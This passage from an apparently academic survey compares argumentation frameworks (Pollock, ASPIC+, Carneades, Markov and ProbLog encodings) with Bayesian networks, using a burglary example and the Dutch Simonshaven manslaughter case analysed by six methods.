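A better explanation is that the bridge doesn't need every measurement to be right, because small errors matter little and engineers add a safety margin. If one wrong measurement would make the bridge collapse, the chance of collapse would be 63%, and the engineer ought to hesitate. The weakest-link rule gives the calculation the same strength in both cases. Pollock could reply that this strength measures justification, not risk, but the engineer needs to know the risk.

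Pollock's lottery examples raise a similar problem. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and each of the others has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. There is a strong argument that ticket 2 will lose, another that ticket 3 will lose, and so on. Since some ticket must win, these arguments together form an argument that ticket 1 will win. The weakest step in that argument has a probability of about 0.9999, so the argument counts as strong even though its conclusion has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

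Pollock avoids this conclusion because the direct argument that ticket 1 will lose is even stronger. But he thinks the opposing argument weakens the direct one, and proposes subtracting the weaker argument's strength from the stronger's. We would then be less justified in expecting ticket 1 to lose here than in a ten-ticket lottery where it has the same one-in-a-million chance of winning. Someone deciding whether to buy ticket 1 has no reason to treat the two lotteries differently, so this example seems to count against the weakest-link rule.

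### Two reasons for one conclusion

So far each side has had one argument. Accrual is the combination of several arguments for the same conclusion. Verheij's *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* gives the example of a judge deciding whether to punish John, a first offender. The judge might let him off if he had only robbed someone or only injured someone, but if he has done both, the two reasons together may outweigh his being a first offender.

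For beliefs, the strengths of two reasons don't determine their combined strength. Pollock imagines that Brown and Smith both report the assassination of the president of Fredonia. In some communities people speak independently, but in others they might confirm each other's stories mainly when the stories are invented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assassination has a starting probability of 0.5, and that each man would report it in 50% of cases if it had happened and in 10% if it hadn't. One report then raises the probability to 0.83. The effect of two reports depends on how they are related:

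| Relation between the reports | Both report it if true | Both report it if false | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 1% | 0.96 |
| One copies the other | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |
| They mostly agree on inventions | 5% | 10% | 0.33 |

In the last case, two good reasons for believing the story combine into a reason for doubting it.

Pollock concludes that reasons for belief don't accrue. In his view, if we know how reliable joint reports are, we have one new reason that replaces the two old ones. Otherwise, the conclusion is as justified as the stronger argument alone would make it. That degree of justification is correct for copies, too low for independent reports and much too high for the third case. Pollock accepts that reasons for action can add up, so the judge in Verheij's example is not a counterexample to his view.

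*Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken, 2019) instead allows reasons to accrue under three principles. First, a combination of reasons may be weaker than its parts. Second, once reasons are combined, the parts can no longer support conclusions separately. Otherwise, Brown's report alone could still establish the assassination in the third case. Third, flawed arguments are left out of the combination, so if one witness was hallucinating, only the other's testimony counts.

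The model ranks sets of arguments to satisfy these principles. In *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Prakken shows that the model can handle two reasons that each lose to an opposing argument but defeat it together, and two that each win alone but lose together. The user still has to supply the ranking, and five reasons can form 31 sets. Prakken's consistency theorem does not apply to these cases because it excludes rules that share a conclusion.

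A program can work out some of the overlap from the arguments themselves. Suppose two arguments share a premise with a confidence of 0.8, and each applies a different rule with a confidence of 0.9. Each argument has a strength of 0.72, and treating them as independent would give a combined support of 0.92. Tammet's program counts the shared premise only once and gives 0.79. But if a user enters the same uncertain statement twice, the program treats the entries as separate sources, so it can't detect when a report that looks new is a copy.

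### The missing joint probability

A Bayesian answers all of these problems the same way, by finding the probability of the conclusion given all the evidence together. For the academic, that is the share of Danish speakers among people like her. For Nixon, it is the share of pacifists among Quaker Republicans, and for Fredonia, the share of true stories among those that both men report. This is hard to fault as an account of what the right answer is, and even Pollock relies on it for testimony.

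Proponents of argumentation reply that this probability is often unavailable. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person can combine in 1,024 ways, and for most combinations nobody will have collected any data. Bayesians then also need independence assumptions, like the one in the Nixon calculation. Prakken traces the difficulty to the fact that Bayesian reasoning takes in all the evidence at once, while argumentation compares particular arguments that conflict. Argumentation can start with whatever rules people have, and someone who learns that an independence assumption is false can challenge it with a counterargument.

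But missing data don't make the higher number a better guide. A program that chooses the argument with the higher probability, 0.8 over 0.7, would report that Nixon was not a pacifist. It would be more accurate to leave the conflict open, or to report that under one independence assumption the probability that he was a pacifist rises from 0.37 to 0.84 as the share of pacifists in the population falls from 50% to 10%. The user would then know to look up that share.

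## Turning arguments into Bayesian networks and back

Choosing the stronger of two conflicting arguments went wrong because it ignored how probable the conclusion is given all the evidence. A Bayesian network can supply that probability, and Prakken proved that a consistent set of accepted arguments specifies part of one. Researchers have built translations from argument graphs to Bayesian networks and back, but each translation preserves different things, so the two are not interchangeable notations.

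### One burglary in both notations

Bex and Renooij, in *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network*, use a burglary case that shows most of the differences. A slightly simplified version has three arguments against a suspect and one objection:

- The lab reports a match, so the suspect's shoes presumably made the footprints near the scene.
- A witness testifies that the suspect had a motive, so the suspect presumably had one.
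- The suspect had a motive and the suspect's shoes made the footprints, so the suspect presumably committed the burglary.
- Somebody mixed up the samples at the lab, so the match is no reason to think that the suspect's shoes made the footprints.

The objection undercuts the first argument. A Bayesian network for the same case could have arrows from motive to testimony, from motive to burglary, from burglary to footprints, and from both footprints and mix-up to match. With invented numbers, its tables might be:

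| Variable | State of its parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | (none) | 0.2 |
| Testimony | motive | 0.8 |
| Testimony | no motive | 0.1 |
| Burglary | motive | 0.1 |
| Burglary | no motive | 0.01 |
| Footprints from the suspect's shoes | burglary | 0.8 |
| Footprints from the suspect's shoes | no burglary | 0.01 |
| Mix-up | (none) | 0.02 |
| Match | footprints, no mix-up | 0.9 |
| Match | no footprints, no mix-up | 0.01 |
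| Match | mix-up, with or without footprints | 0.5 |

Before any evidence, the probability that the suspect committed the burglary is 0.028. The testimony raises it to 0.07, and the match then raises it to 0.65. If the defence proves a mix-up, the probability falls back to 0.07, because after a mix-up a match is equally probable whoever made the footprints.

### Carneades as a network of zeros and ones

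The translation by Grabmair and colleagues starts from a Carneades graph. It creates a node for each statement, which can be in (accepted) or out, and a node for each argument, which either applies or doesn't. Every entry in the tables is 0 or 1, so the network simply copies what Carneades would do. In the burglary case, the mix-up is an exception to the argument from the match, and that argument's table is:

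| Match report | Mix-up | Probability that the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| In | Out | 1 |
| In | In | 0 |
| Out | In or out | 0 |

The undercutting attack has become the 0 in the second row of the table for the step it questions, not the table for the footprints. The proof standards and argument weights go into the tables for the statements, so anyone who changes a weight has to generate the tables again.

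The modeller uses probabilities between 0 and 1 when unsure what the audience will accept. Suppose a jury will accept the lab report with probability 0.9, the testimony with 0.8 and the mix-up with 0.3. The argument from the match then applies with probability 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. If the defence has no other arguments, the jury accepts that the suspect committed the burglary with probability 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.50.

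This number is the prosecution's chance of persuading the jury, not the probability that the suspect is guilty, and it does not depend on the starting probability of 0.028. Grabmair and colleagues make this distinction and recommend the number for planning a case. In their example of the farmer accused of arson, the defence has a 52% chance of preventing the jury from finding a motive. If the lawyer makes revenge look less plausible, so that the jury accepts it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance rises to 68%. Persuading the jury that loyalty between brothers outweighs revenge is the better strategy, because it raises the chance to 79%.

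The translation is meant to give the same result as Carneades for every statement. Grabmair and colleagues support this with a worked example but did not yet have a full proof. They also don't claim that the translation works in reverse, since a Bayesian network need not correspond to any Carneades graph.

### Many networks for the same arguments

Bex and Renooij want a network about the burglary itself, not about the jury. They conclude that a set of arguments can't determine such a network and can only constrain it. Their method for building one has five steps:

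1. Create one node for each statement together with its negation. "The suspect had a motive" and "the suspect had no motive" become two values of one variable.
2. Draw a line without a direction between any two nodes that an inference or an attack connects. The mix-up gets a line to the match and another to the footprints.
3. For each undercutting attack, remove the line between the objection and the conclusion, and point arrows from both of them to the premise. The mix-up and the footprints now both have arrows to the match.
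4. Point the remaining lines from cause to effect where possible, and in any direction otherwise. Motive leads to burglary and burglary leads to footprints.
5. Check that the graph has no cycles and that evidence can still influence everything it should. If not, remove or reverse arrows with the help of someone who knows the case.

The result is the network above. Step 3 makes the undercutting attack a case of explaining away. The match is evidence both that the suspect's shoes made the footprints and that there was a mix-up, and it raises the probability of a mix-up from 0.02 to 0.13. If a mix-up is then proved, it explains the match, and the probability that the suspect's shoes made the footprints falls from 0.76 to 0.065.

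Other networks fit the arguments equally well, and some differ only in the direction of their arrows. For example, the arrows could start at the footprints and run to burglary, motive and testimony. With suitable probability tables, this network would give every combination of facts the same probability as the original. Four versions of the burglary graph are interchangeable in this way. A judge's argument and a forensic expert's network can therefore look different even when the two people agree about the case.

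The same arguments also fit networks with different numbers, which is a more serious problem. The burglary network needs 12 numbers, and the arguments supply none of them. Bex and Renooij require only that the conclusion of a defeasible rule have a probability above 0 given the premises. For an undercutting attack, they require the objection to lower the probability of the conclusion. If both burglary probabilities in the table are divided by 100, the network still meets both requirements, but the probability that the suspect is guilty, given the testimony and the match, drops from 0.65 to 0.02.

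Stricter requirements are possible. The network with the lower burglary probabilities would pass if the premises only had to raise the probability of the conclusion, but it would fail if they had to make the conclusion more probable than not, because a motive and matching shoes would give burglary a probability of only 0.07. Bex and Renooij also mention a stricter rule for undercutting, under which a known objection reduces the probability of the conclusion to 0. This would be a mistake in the burglary case, since a mix-up at the lab doesn't prove that somebody else made the footprints. Bex and Renooij leave the choice open because researchers disagree about what a defeasible rule means in terms of probability.

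Even weak constraints can expose errors in an existing network. In Bex and Renooij's example, an expert who knows little about the case builds a network. It includes the witness's reliability, which the constraints allow even though no argument mentions it. But it omits whether the suspect had the opportunity, which the suspect denies in Bex and Renooij's full version of the case. It also connects the mix-up to the match so that, once the match is known, a mix-up makes no difference to the footprints. The constraint on undercutting reveals that the judge's objection therefore has no effect.

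Later work automated more of the construction. Wieten, Bex and colleagues, in *Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments*, use causal information to build the complete graph and constrain some of the probabilities. Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2021), in *Information graphs and their use for Bayesian network graph construction*, identify assumptions under which a program can build the initial graph without human help. A person still has to supply the numerical probabilities, including the base rate.

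### Reading arguments off a network

Translating a network into arguments is useful when a court already has the network but can't follow it. In *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016) first build a support graph, which shows the possible routes from evidence to the conclusion. They then use the actual evidence to turn the graph into arguments. One variable supports another if learning its value raises or lowers the other's probability.

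For the burglary network, the program builds the support graph as follows:

1. It starts with burglary, the variable of interest.
2. It adds the neighbours of burglary as supporters. These are motive and footprints.
3. It adds testimony as a supporter of motive.
4. It adds match as a supporter of footprints. It also adds mix-up as a direct supporter of footprints, because both can cause a match.

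At each node, the program keeps a list of variables that it may not use later on the same route. The list prevents circular reasoning, in which burglary would support footprints and footprints would support burglary. It also prevents mix-up from supporting match. Otherwise, the program could infer that a mix-up made a match more likely, and that the match made it more likely that the suspect's shoes left the footprints. Each inference is reasonable by itself, but together they treat an objection as evidence against the suspect.

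The second phase starts from the evidence. Suppose the court has the testimony and the match but knows nothing about a mix-up. The program removes mix-up from the graph, because it is unobserved and nothing supports it. The program then turns each remaining link into defeasible rules, one for each possible outcome. The same evidence produces one argument that the suspect committed the burglary and another that the suspect did not. The program calculates the strength of each argument from the original network and accepts the stronger one.

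| Conclusion | Likelihood ratio of the evidence used for it | Probability given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect had a motive | 8 | 0.85 |
| The suspect's shoes made the footprints | 45 | 0.76 |
| The suspect committed the burglary | 66 | 0.65 |

The user can choose either measure of strength. If the defence proves the mix-up, the argument that the suspect did not commit the burglary is the stronger one, at 0.93. Timmer and colleagues read such an argument as holding "because or despite" its premises. In this case, the suspect is probably innocent because of the mix-up, despite the match and the testimony.

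In the same situation, measuring the strength of arguments by likelihood ratios leaves no undefeated argument about the burglary, even though the testimony still has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in favour of guilt. After a mix-up, the match has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the arguments for and against the footprints are equally strong and defeat each other. Every argument about the burglary relies on one of those two, so it is defeated as well.

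Timmer and colleagues prove that two networks produce the same support graph if they differ only in interchangeable arrows. All four versions of the burglary graph therefore lead to the same arguments, which removes one of the most confusing features of Bayesian networks. The support graph is no larger than the network if there is at most one route between any two variables, as in the burglary case, but in the worst case its size can grow exponentially.

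In *A Structure-guided Approach to Capturing Bayesian Reasoning about Legal Evidence in Argumentation*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2015) point out that an earlier method by Vreeswijk can't handle explaining away, the reasoning that rules out the mix-up, and that Keppens's earlier argument diagrams show only one side of a case.

A real civil case shows why the choice of measure matters. A car skidded and crashed, and the passenger blamed the driver for speeding through a bend. The driver blamed the passenger, who was drunk, for pulling the handbrake. In the network that Timmer and colleagues use, the evidence favours the driver not having been speeding by a likelihood ratio of only 2.8. But the final odds against speeding are about 280,000 to 1, because the network starts with a 1 in 100,000 probability that the driver was speeding. A court that saw only the final odds might think the tyre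 marks and the handbrake had decided the case, when nearly all of the certainty came from the starting assumption.

When the user chooses probabilities to measure strength, an argument's strength is the probability of its conclusion given all the evidence. Prakken notes that two arguments with the same evidence and conclusion are then equally strong, even if their intermediate steps differ. In the burglary case, an argument that goes from the testimony to "no motive", and from there and the footprints to burglary, also has a strength of 0.65. The program has to reject it by comparing its intermediate step, "no motive" (0.15), with "motive" (0.85), which is impossible in a graph that treats each argument as a single node.

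Timmer and colleagues stress that the arguments explain the network's calculation and don't replace it. Sevilla (2021) goes further in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, using independent arguments extracted from a network to approximate message passing, a standard way to calculate the network's probabilities.

### Arguments for a particular listener

In 1998, Zukerman, McConachy and Korb described a system that also took the audience into account. According to Grabmair and colleagues, it mapped two Bayesian networks onto each other: one represented knowledge of the subject and determined whether an argument was strong, and the other represented the audience and determined whether the argument would persuade them.

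Suppose a juror thinks the witness would have testified to a motive whether or not there was one. In the juror's network the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the testimony and the match together raise the probability of guilt to only 0.42, instead of 0.65. A program with both networks can detect that the juror will find the argument weaker than it is, and look for evidence about the witness's honesty. It can also detect an argument that would persuade the juror but shouldn't. An argument graph with a single set of strengths can't represent the difference between how strong an argument is and how strong the juror will find it.

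### Putting networks inside argument graphs

Some researchers have looked for exact mathematical correspondences instead of explanations. In *Introducing Bayesian Argumentation Networks*, Gabbay and Rodrigues (2016) encode a Bayesian network as an argument graph with numerical attacks. For each variable without parents, they add a node for its negation. The variable and its negation attack each other, which allows the variable to have any prior probability.

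For a variable with parents, the graph contains extra arguments for every combination of the parents' states. In the burglary case, the match has two parents, so there are four combinations. Each gets a value equal to the product of the parents' probabilities, and the entry from the match's table sets how strongly that value is passed on. A special kind of joint attack then adds up the results. The starting probability of the footprints is 0.032, so the calculation is:

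P(match) = 0.032 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.032 × 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.968 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.968 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.048

Gabbay and Rodrigues prove that every variable keeps the probability this kind of calculation gives it. But the calculation runs only from causes to effects. It gives the probability that the lab will report a match, while a court needs the probability of burglary given a reported match. Gabbay and Rodrigues leave reasoning from effects to causes to future work.

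The multiplication also assumes that a variable's parents are independent, which Bayesian networks don't require. Suppose half of all suspects are former employees, who all have both a grudge and a key, and no other suspect has either. Motive and opportunity then occur together in 50% of cases, but multiplying their probabilities gives 25%. The theorem therefore covers standard Bayesian networks only where a variable's parents are independent, as in the burglary network.

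### Argument graphs as Markov networks

Bayesian networks can't contain cycles, but argument graphs often do. Potyka's *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks* avoids this problem by using a Markov network, whose links have no direction. The network gives each possible state a score by multiplying several factors, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores so that the results add up to 1.

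In Potyka's encoding, each argument is labelled in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Under Dung's rules, an argument must be in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Each argument has a factor that is 1 if its label follows these rules and 0 otherwise. Every labelling that follows the rules throughout gets the same probability, and all others get 0. An argument's probability is therefore the share of rule-following labellings in which it is accepted.

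Suppose a technician remembers a mix-up, but the lab's log shows that there was none. These two arguments attack each other, and the argument for a mix-up also attacks the argument from the match. There are three permitted labellings:

| Mix-up | Log | Match |
|---|---|---|
| In | Out | Out |
| Out | In | In |
| Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The argument from the match has a probability of 1/3. If the modeller excludes labellings with undecided arguments, it rises to 1/2.

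This encoding preserves Dung's verdicts. An argument has a probability above 0 if at least one labelling accepts it, and a probability of 1 if all of them do. The probabilities also satisfy some of Hunter and Thimm's conditions, including coherence and rationality. But they are based on counts of labellings and don't reflect the strength of the evidence. The result is 1/3 whether labs mix up one sample in fifty or one in two, so it isn't the probability that the match is correct.

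Potyka considers these probabilities interesting in their own right and suggests using existing software for Markov networks to solve problems about argument graphs. In simple tests, one such program handled graphs of 60 arguments within seconds. The best specialised programs for argument graphs could already handle hundreds of arguments, so Potyka sees more promise in using Markov network software on graphs that also contain supports, which can have many more labellings.

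### ProbLog as argumentation

The closest link between the two traditions may come from programming. In the ProbLog language, a program consists of logical rules and of facts with independent probabilities. ProbLog answers a question by calculating the probability that the answer follows from the rules and a random selection of the facts. *smProbLog* (2023) notes that such languages can be viewed as a generalisation of Bayesian networks.

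The table for the match in the burglary network can become a small program. It has four random facts: a mix-up (0.02), a successful comparison (0.9), a false match (0.01) and a lucky match after a mix-up (0.5). Three rules say when the lab reports a match:

- The suspect's shoes made the footprints, there was no mix-up, and the comparison was successful.
- The suspect's shoes did not make the footprints, there was no mix-up, and there was a false match.
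- There was a mix-up and a lucky match.

If the suspect's shoes made the footprints, the program gives a match a probability of 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.892, the same as the network does.

Toni, Potyka and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* that ProbLog is an instance of a form of probabilistic argumentation that builds on assumption-based argumentation. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a derivation from assumptions, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. In the burglary program, "there was no mix-up" can be an assumption, and the random fact that there was a mix-up attacks it. The probabilities ProbLog calculates are therefore also probabilities in an argumentation system, and Toni and colleagues hope to use this to explain ProbLog's answers with arguments.

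A program can reproduce a Bayesian network's tables, which is good evidence that some argumentation systems can express everything in a Bayesian network, but this doesn't show that every argument graph is a Bayesian network. Ordinary ProbLog requires each random selection of facts to determine which statements are true. The dispute between the technician and the log doesn't meet this condition, because either could be right even after the facts are selected. *SMProbLog* (Totis, Kimmig and De Raedt, 2021) extends the language to programs with several possible truth assignments, because argumentation problems require them.

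### What each direction loses

Turning a network into arguments can hide the base rate. If we divide the burglary probabilities by 100, the likelihood ratio for guilt changes only from 66 to 63, while the probability of guilt falls from 0.65 to 0.02. A judge who saw only arguments labelled with likelihood ratios would hardly notice the difference. Probability labels would reveal it, but they don't separate the base rate from the evidence, as the case of the skidding car shows.

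Turning a network into arguments can also lose dependencies between sources. Suppose a second witness testifies to the motive. If this witness only repeats the first, the method of Timmer and colleagues correctly removes the second testimony. But if the second witness has some knowledge of their own and was also influenced by the first, both testimonies appear as premises, just as they would for two independent witnesses, and only the strength differs. Two independent witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 8 each would have a combined ratio of 64, while partly dependent ones might have a combined ratio of 20. The reader can't see from the arguments why it is lower.

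Turning arguments into a Bayesian network removes cycles, often without harm. For example, the technician's account conflicts with the log over a single fact, so the two become pieces of evidence about one variable. The case is harder when three witnesses each testify only that the next is unreliable, with the third accusing the first. Their arguments attack each other in a cycle, and Dung's grounded and preferred extensions are both empty.

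A Bayesian can avoid the circle by making each testimony depend on the reliability of both the speaker and the person accused. If each witness has a prior probability of 0.5 of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses answer at random, the posterior probability that each is reliable is 2/7, or about 0.29. This is more informative than an empty extension, but it requires an assumption about unreliable witnesses that the original arguments didn't contain.

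The network also doesn't record who objected to what. It gives a mix-up a probability of 0.02 whether or not the defence has raised the possibility. Someone who only wants to know whether the suspect is guilty doesn't need this record, but a court also has to decide whether each side has met its burden of proof.

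## One criminal case analysed by six methods

The burglary network in the last section needed 12 numbers, all invented. In a real trial somebody has to choose such numbers and defend them, often without data, and some critics think reasoning without numbers is safer. Six analyses of a Dutch manslaughter case, published together in 2020, allow a comparison of the two approaches. Two use probabilities throughout, three use none, and one uses a ranking that can be read as probabilities. According to Prakken and colleagues, who edited the collection, all the analysts worked from the court rulings and both sides' arguments on appeal, and none had the full case files.

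### The killing near Simonshaven

On the evening of 11 August 2011, somebody hit and strangled a woman in the woods near Simonshaven, a village close to Rotterdam. She had been out with her husband. The analysts use the pseudonyms Jenny and Ed Lourens for the couple. Ed said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke up next to his wife's body. Once he became a suspect, he refused to answer questions.

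Di Bello (2019) summarises the evidence in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*. Much of it pointed to Ed. He had Jenny's blood on his clothes and gunshot residue on his hands. Witnesses heard a shot at about 8:15 pm, but he did not stop a passing car until about 40 minutes later and never called the emergency services. A witness had seen a car at a nearby pumping station, where the current could have carried away a gun. The couple had been living apart, and relatives said he had threatened her. The trial court convicted him in 2012.

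It then emerged that another man, whom the analysts call Perry Sultan, had attacked and killed other women in the same area. Perry had a map marked with crosses, and the police found a pit near one of the marked spots, close to where Jenny died. An accomplice said Perry hid in such pits. But investigators found no trace of him at the scene. As Verheij (2019) reports in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, Ed had also described a bulky white man, while Perry was of normal to thin build and looked southern European. The appeal court upheld Ed's conviction in 2015.

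### A network built from standard parts

*Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) presents a network for the case that took roughly 25 hours of combined work to build. The network is made of "idioms", small patterns that recur in legal cases. The most common idiom is for evidence that may be wrong. It works like the earlier network for expert testimony but has a single node for the source's credibility. The report has a likelihood ratio of 99 if the source is credible and 1 if not.

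Fenton and colleagues gave independent witnesses a 90% chance of being credible and Ed's associates only 30%. If a source who isn't credible is equally likely to say yes or no, a single report has a likelihood ratio of about 16 from an independent witness and 1.8 from an associate. Another idiom links causes to consequences, such as owning a gun, using it in the killing and throwing it away at the pumping station.

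The idiom for motive and opportunity treats both as necessary for guilt. Opportunity usually means that the suspect was at the scene, which nobody disputed here. Fenton and colleagues therefore used the number of people in the wood and assumed that, before any other evidence, each was equally likely to be the killer. Ed's share is 1 in 20 if there were 20 people and 1 in 100 if there were 100. Guilt in the network also requires a motive and the physical ability to kill the victim, so its starting probability is just over 1%.

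Fenton and colleagues regard this prior as expressing the presumption of innocence, because it treats the defendant like anyone else who was there. *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court* (2024) also concludes that the supposed conflict between priors and the presumption of innocence is not a real problem.

The probability of guilt changes as follows when they add the evidence step by step:

| Evidence added | Probability of guilt |
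|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Ed's physical ability and motive | 21% |
| Associates say he owned such a gun; a witness saw a car at the pumping station | 53% |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple at their car when Ed says they were walking | 96% |
| The police handled the scene badly and found no other man | 80% |
| Evidence about Perry, and Ed's claim that a man attacked them | 46% |
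| Perry does not fit Ed's description | 74% |

The final figure is below the 95% that Fenton and colleagues take as the threshold for conviction. The last two rows also show how much Perry affects the network's result. The evidence in the second-to-last row divides the odds of guilt by nearly 5, but the poor match with Ed's description multiplies them by more than 3. Together, they divide the odds by only about 1.4, which is surprisingly little for the discovery of a killer much like the one Ed had claimed to have met. Someone who expects a poor description from a man who has just been knocked unconscious would put the probability of guilt closer to 46%.

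### Changing the numbers

Fenton and colleagues admit that most of their probabilities are subjective. To find out how much this matters, they used sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a model's result moves when its inputs change. They changed each of the network's 99 independent probabilities separately. Only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two could raise it above 99%.

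Reaching 95% required large changes to the network's probabilities. For example, the chance that the police miss an attacker if they handle the scene badly would have to fall from 50% to below 8%. Another way is to assume that the forensic evidence is certainly credible. Fenton and colleagues consider such values unreasonable and call their model reasonably robust.

This test is useful, but changing one number at a time can't show what several smaller changes would do together. Raising the probability of guilt from 74% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 6.7. Three changes that each multiply the odds by 1.9 would be enough, and two analysts could easily differ by that much on three questions. The result can also move far in Ed's favour, as the probability of guilt falls to about 18% if the forensic evidence is not credible.

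The number of people in the wood mattered most. The network assumes there were at least 10. If we knew there were exactly 10, the same evidence would make guilt just over 95% probable. Discussions of this point led Fenton, Dahlman and others to develop the "opportunity prior", which bases the starting probability more carefully on how many people were at the crime scene. Fenton and colleagues expect that it would have given a lower number of people in this case.

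So their network is robust to most of its numbers, but not to this one. That is still useful to know, because investigators can look into how many people were in a small area on a summer evening. The importance of this number would be much harder to notice from a written verdict.

### Bundles of evidence

Dahlman (2020), in *De-Biasing Legal Fact-Finders with Bayesian Thinking*, used Bayes' rule without a network. When two pieces of evidence depended on each other, he either estimated the likelihood ratio of one given the other or bundled them under a single ratio. In the ferry example, the clerk's message and the receptionist's forwarded copy would form a bundle with a ratio of 9. Prakken and colleagues describe the method as mathematically correct and easier to use than a network, but less precise about how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

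Dahlman also concluded that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He argued that the courts had made three kinds of mistake:

- They treated two hypotheses as the only possibilities.
- They neglected dependence between pieces of evidence.
- They neglected how probable the evidence would be if Ed were innocent.

He suggested at a workshop, for example, that another criminal might have attacked Ed because of Ed's own criminal activities. Fenton and colleagues left this possibility out because the defence had not proposed it.

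Dahlman helped to develop the opportunity prior but did not use it in his analysis. According to Prakken and colleagues, his final probability might well have exceeded his threshold if he had. The two Bayesian analyses agree on the verdict, but changing the prior might reverse both, so their agreement gives the verdict little extra support.

### Meester's objections

The mathematician Ronald Meester thinks nobody can do a full Bayesian analysis of a case like this one. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (2019), he quotes Dahlman's estimate that one bundle is five times more likely if Ed is guilty, and asks: "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" The choice matters because the ratios multiply. Suppose a case starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 100 and has four independent bundles. The probability of guilt is then 14% if each bundle has a ratio of 2, 86% if each has a ratio of 5, and 99.97%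 if each has a ratio of 25.

Meester expects two teams working independently to produce vastly different networks, and notes that an unpublished network by Dahlman differs greatly from the one by Fenton and colleagues. The sensitivity analysis by Fenton and colleagues only tests changes to the numbers in one network, so it can't show what would happen with other variables or arrows.

Meester also points out that either Ed or the man in the bushes killed Jenny, but the network represents these possibilities as separate variables whose probabilities don't automatically add up to 1. Fenton and colleagues added an extra node to enforce this. Meester reports that they know the solution is not strictly correct but think the error is small. A single variable with two values would have been simpler, but they told him its probability tables would have been too large.

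When the prosecution and the defence independently build rival networks, an analyst can keep both. *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) compares such models, even if they contain different variables. The method gives each model a prior probability, then updates it according to how well the model predicted the evidence.

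Suppose guilt is 95% probable under the prosecution's model and 30% probable under the defence's, and the evidence is twice as probable under the prosecution's model. If both models start with equal weight, the weighted average probability of guilt is 73%. If the defence's model starts with four times the weight of the prosecution's, the average is 52%. Meester objects that this method leaves the original numbers as doubtful as before and requires another choice of priors.

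These are strong reasons not to treat 74% as a measurement, but they give less reason to abandon Bayesian reasoning altogether, and Meester doesn't abandon it. He finds Dahlman's qualitative message convincing and agrees that the courts may have overestimated the strength of the evidence. He also uses numbers in his own casework when they are well founded and relevant, and gives DNA evidence as his main example.

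### Arguments and stories

*An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case* (Prakken, 2020) uses ASPIC+ to build a graph of 13 arguments. The main argument is that Ed had the opportunity, the means and a motive, that his guilt would explain several observations, and that there is no other plausible attacker. A second argument is that Perry is a plausible attacker, and a third is that Perry is not. Other arguments concern which of these two is stronger.

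Prakken left most of the rankings open. The argument for guilt then belongs to some preferred extensions but not to all, so the graph as it stands does not justify a conviction. Whether it would justify one after further ranking depends on three issues:

- Is the argument that Perry is a plausible attacker strong enough to defeat the argument against it?
- Did the police properly investigate traces of another attacker?
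- Can Ed's behaviour after the crime be explained if Perry was the attacker?

Prakken compares this to sensitivity analysis because it shows which choices would change the result, but it doesn't show how large a change has to be. Doubt about a single premise can stop the graph from justifying guilt, although Prakken suggests that removing the premise could leave a somewhat weaker argument.

The graph also depends on judgements the analyst makes before ranking the arguments. Prakken left out arguments he found unconvincing, including the defence's claims that Ed was too weak for the attack and that the marriage had been improving. He also left out Dahlman's suggestion about another criminal. An argument missing from the graph can't affect the result, whereas even a very improbable hypothesis in a Bayesian network can gain support from later evidence. Prakken acknowledges that other analysts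 might well build a different graph.

van Koppen and Mackor (2020), in *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, compare complete accounts of what happened. A good scenario is consistent and detailed, fits general knowledge and explains the facts of the case. They worked through only one part of the case, the supposed attacker, to illustrate the method.

They found a clear mistake in the trial court's reasoning. The court had treated Jenny's blood on Ed's shoes as evidence of his guilt, but he would have been close to her during the attack in either scenario. The blood therefore does little to distinguish between the scenarios, although its exact location might help. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, but one can see the problem without calculating it.

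Van Koppen and Mackor are also impressed that Ed told his story before anyone knew about Perry. The prosecutor said Ed might as well have blamed Martians, because it is so unusual for a man to jump out of the bushes and kill a woman without robbing or raping her. They treat Ed's story as a risky prediction that came true when such a killer was later discovered, and they call the effect of that discovery strong. In the network of Fenton and colleagues, the same discovery had a modest effect after they allowed for the poor description. A number for "strong" would at least show how far the two analyses disagree.

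In *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case*, Bex (2020) compares three stories, in which the killer is Ed, an unknown man or Perry. He uses more than 50 arguments to support or attack parts of these stories. The story in which Ed is guilty has the most evidence for it, the least against it, and the fewest implausible or missing parts. But Bex considers several questions about Perry unsettled, including what the crosses on the map meant.

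Bex prefers to discuss such questions in words. Someone who disagrees that "mad killers are not a common occurrence" can state a counterargument, while in a Bayesian network they would have to replace one prior with another, and the network would not record the disagreement. Having the disagreement in words is an advantage for a court that has to give reasons. However, "not common" could mean one walk in a thousand or one in a hundred million, and the amount of evidence needed to overcome it would be very different.

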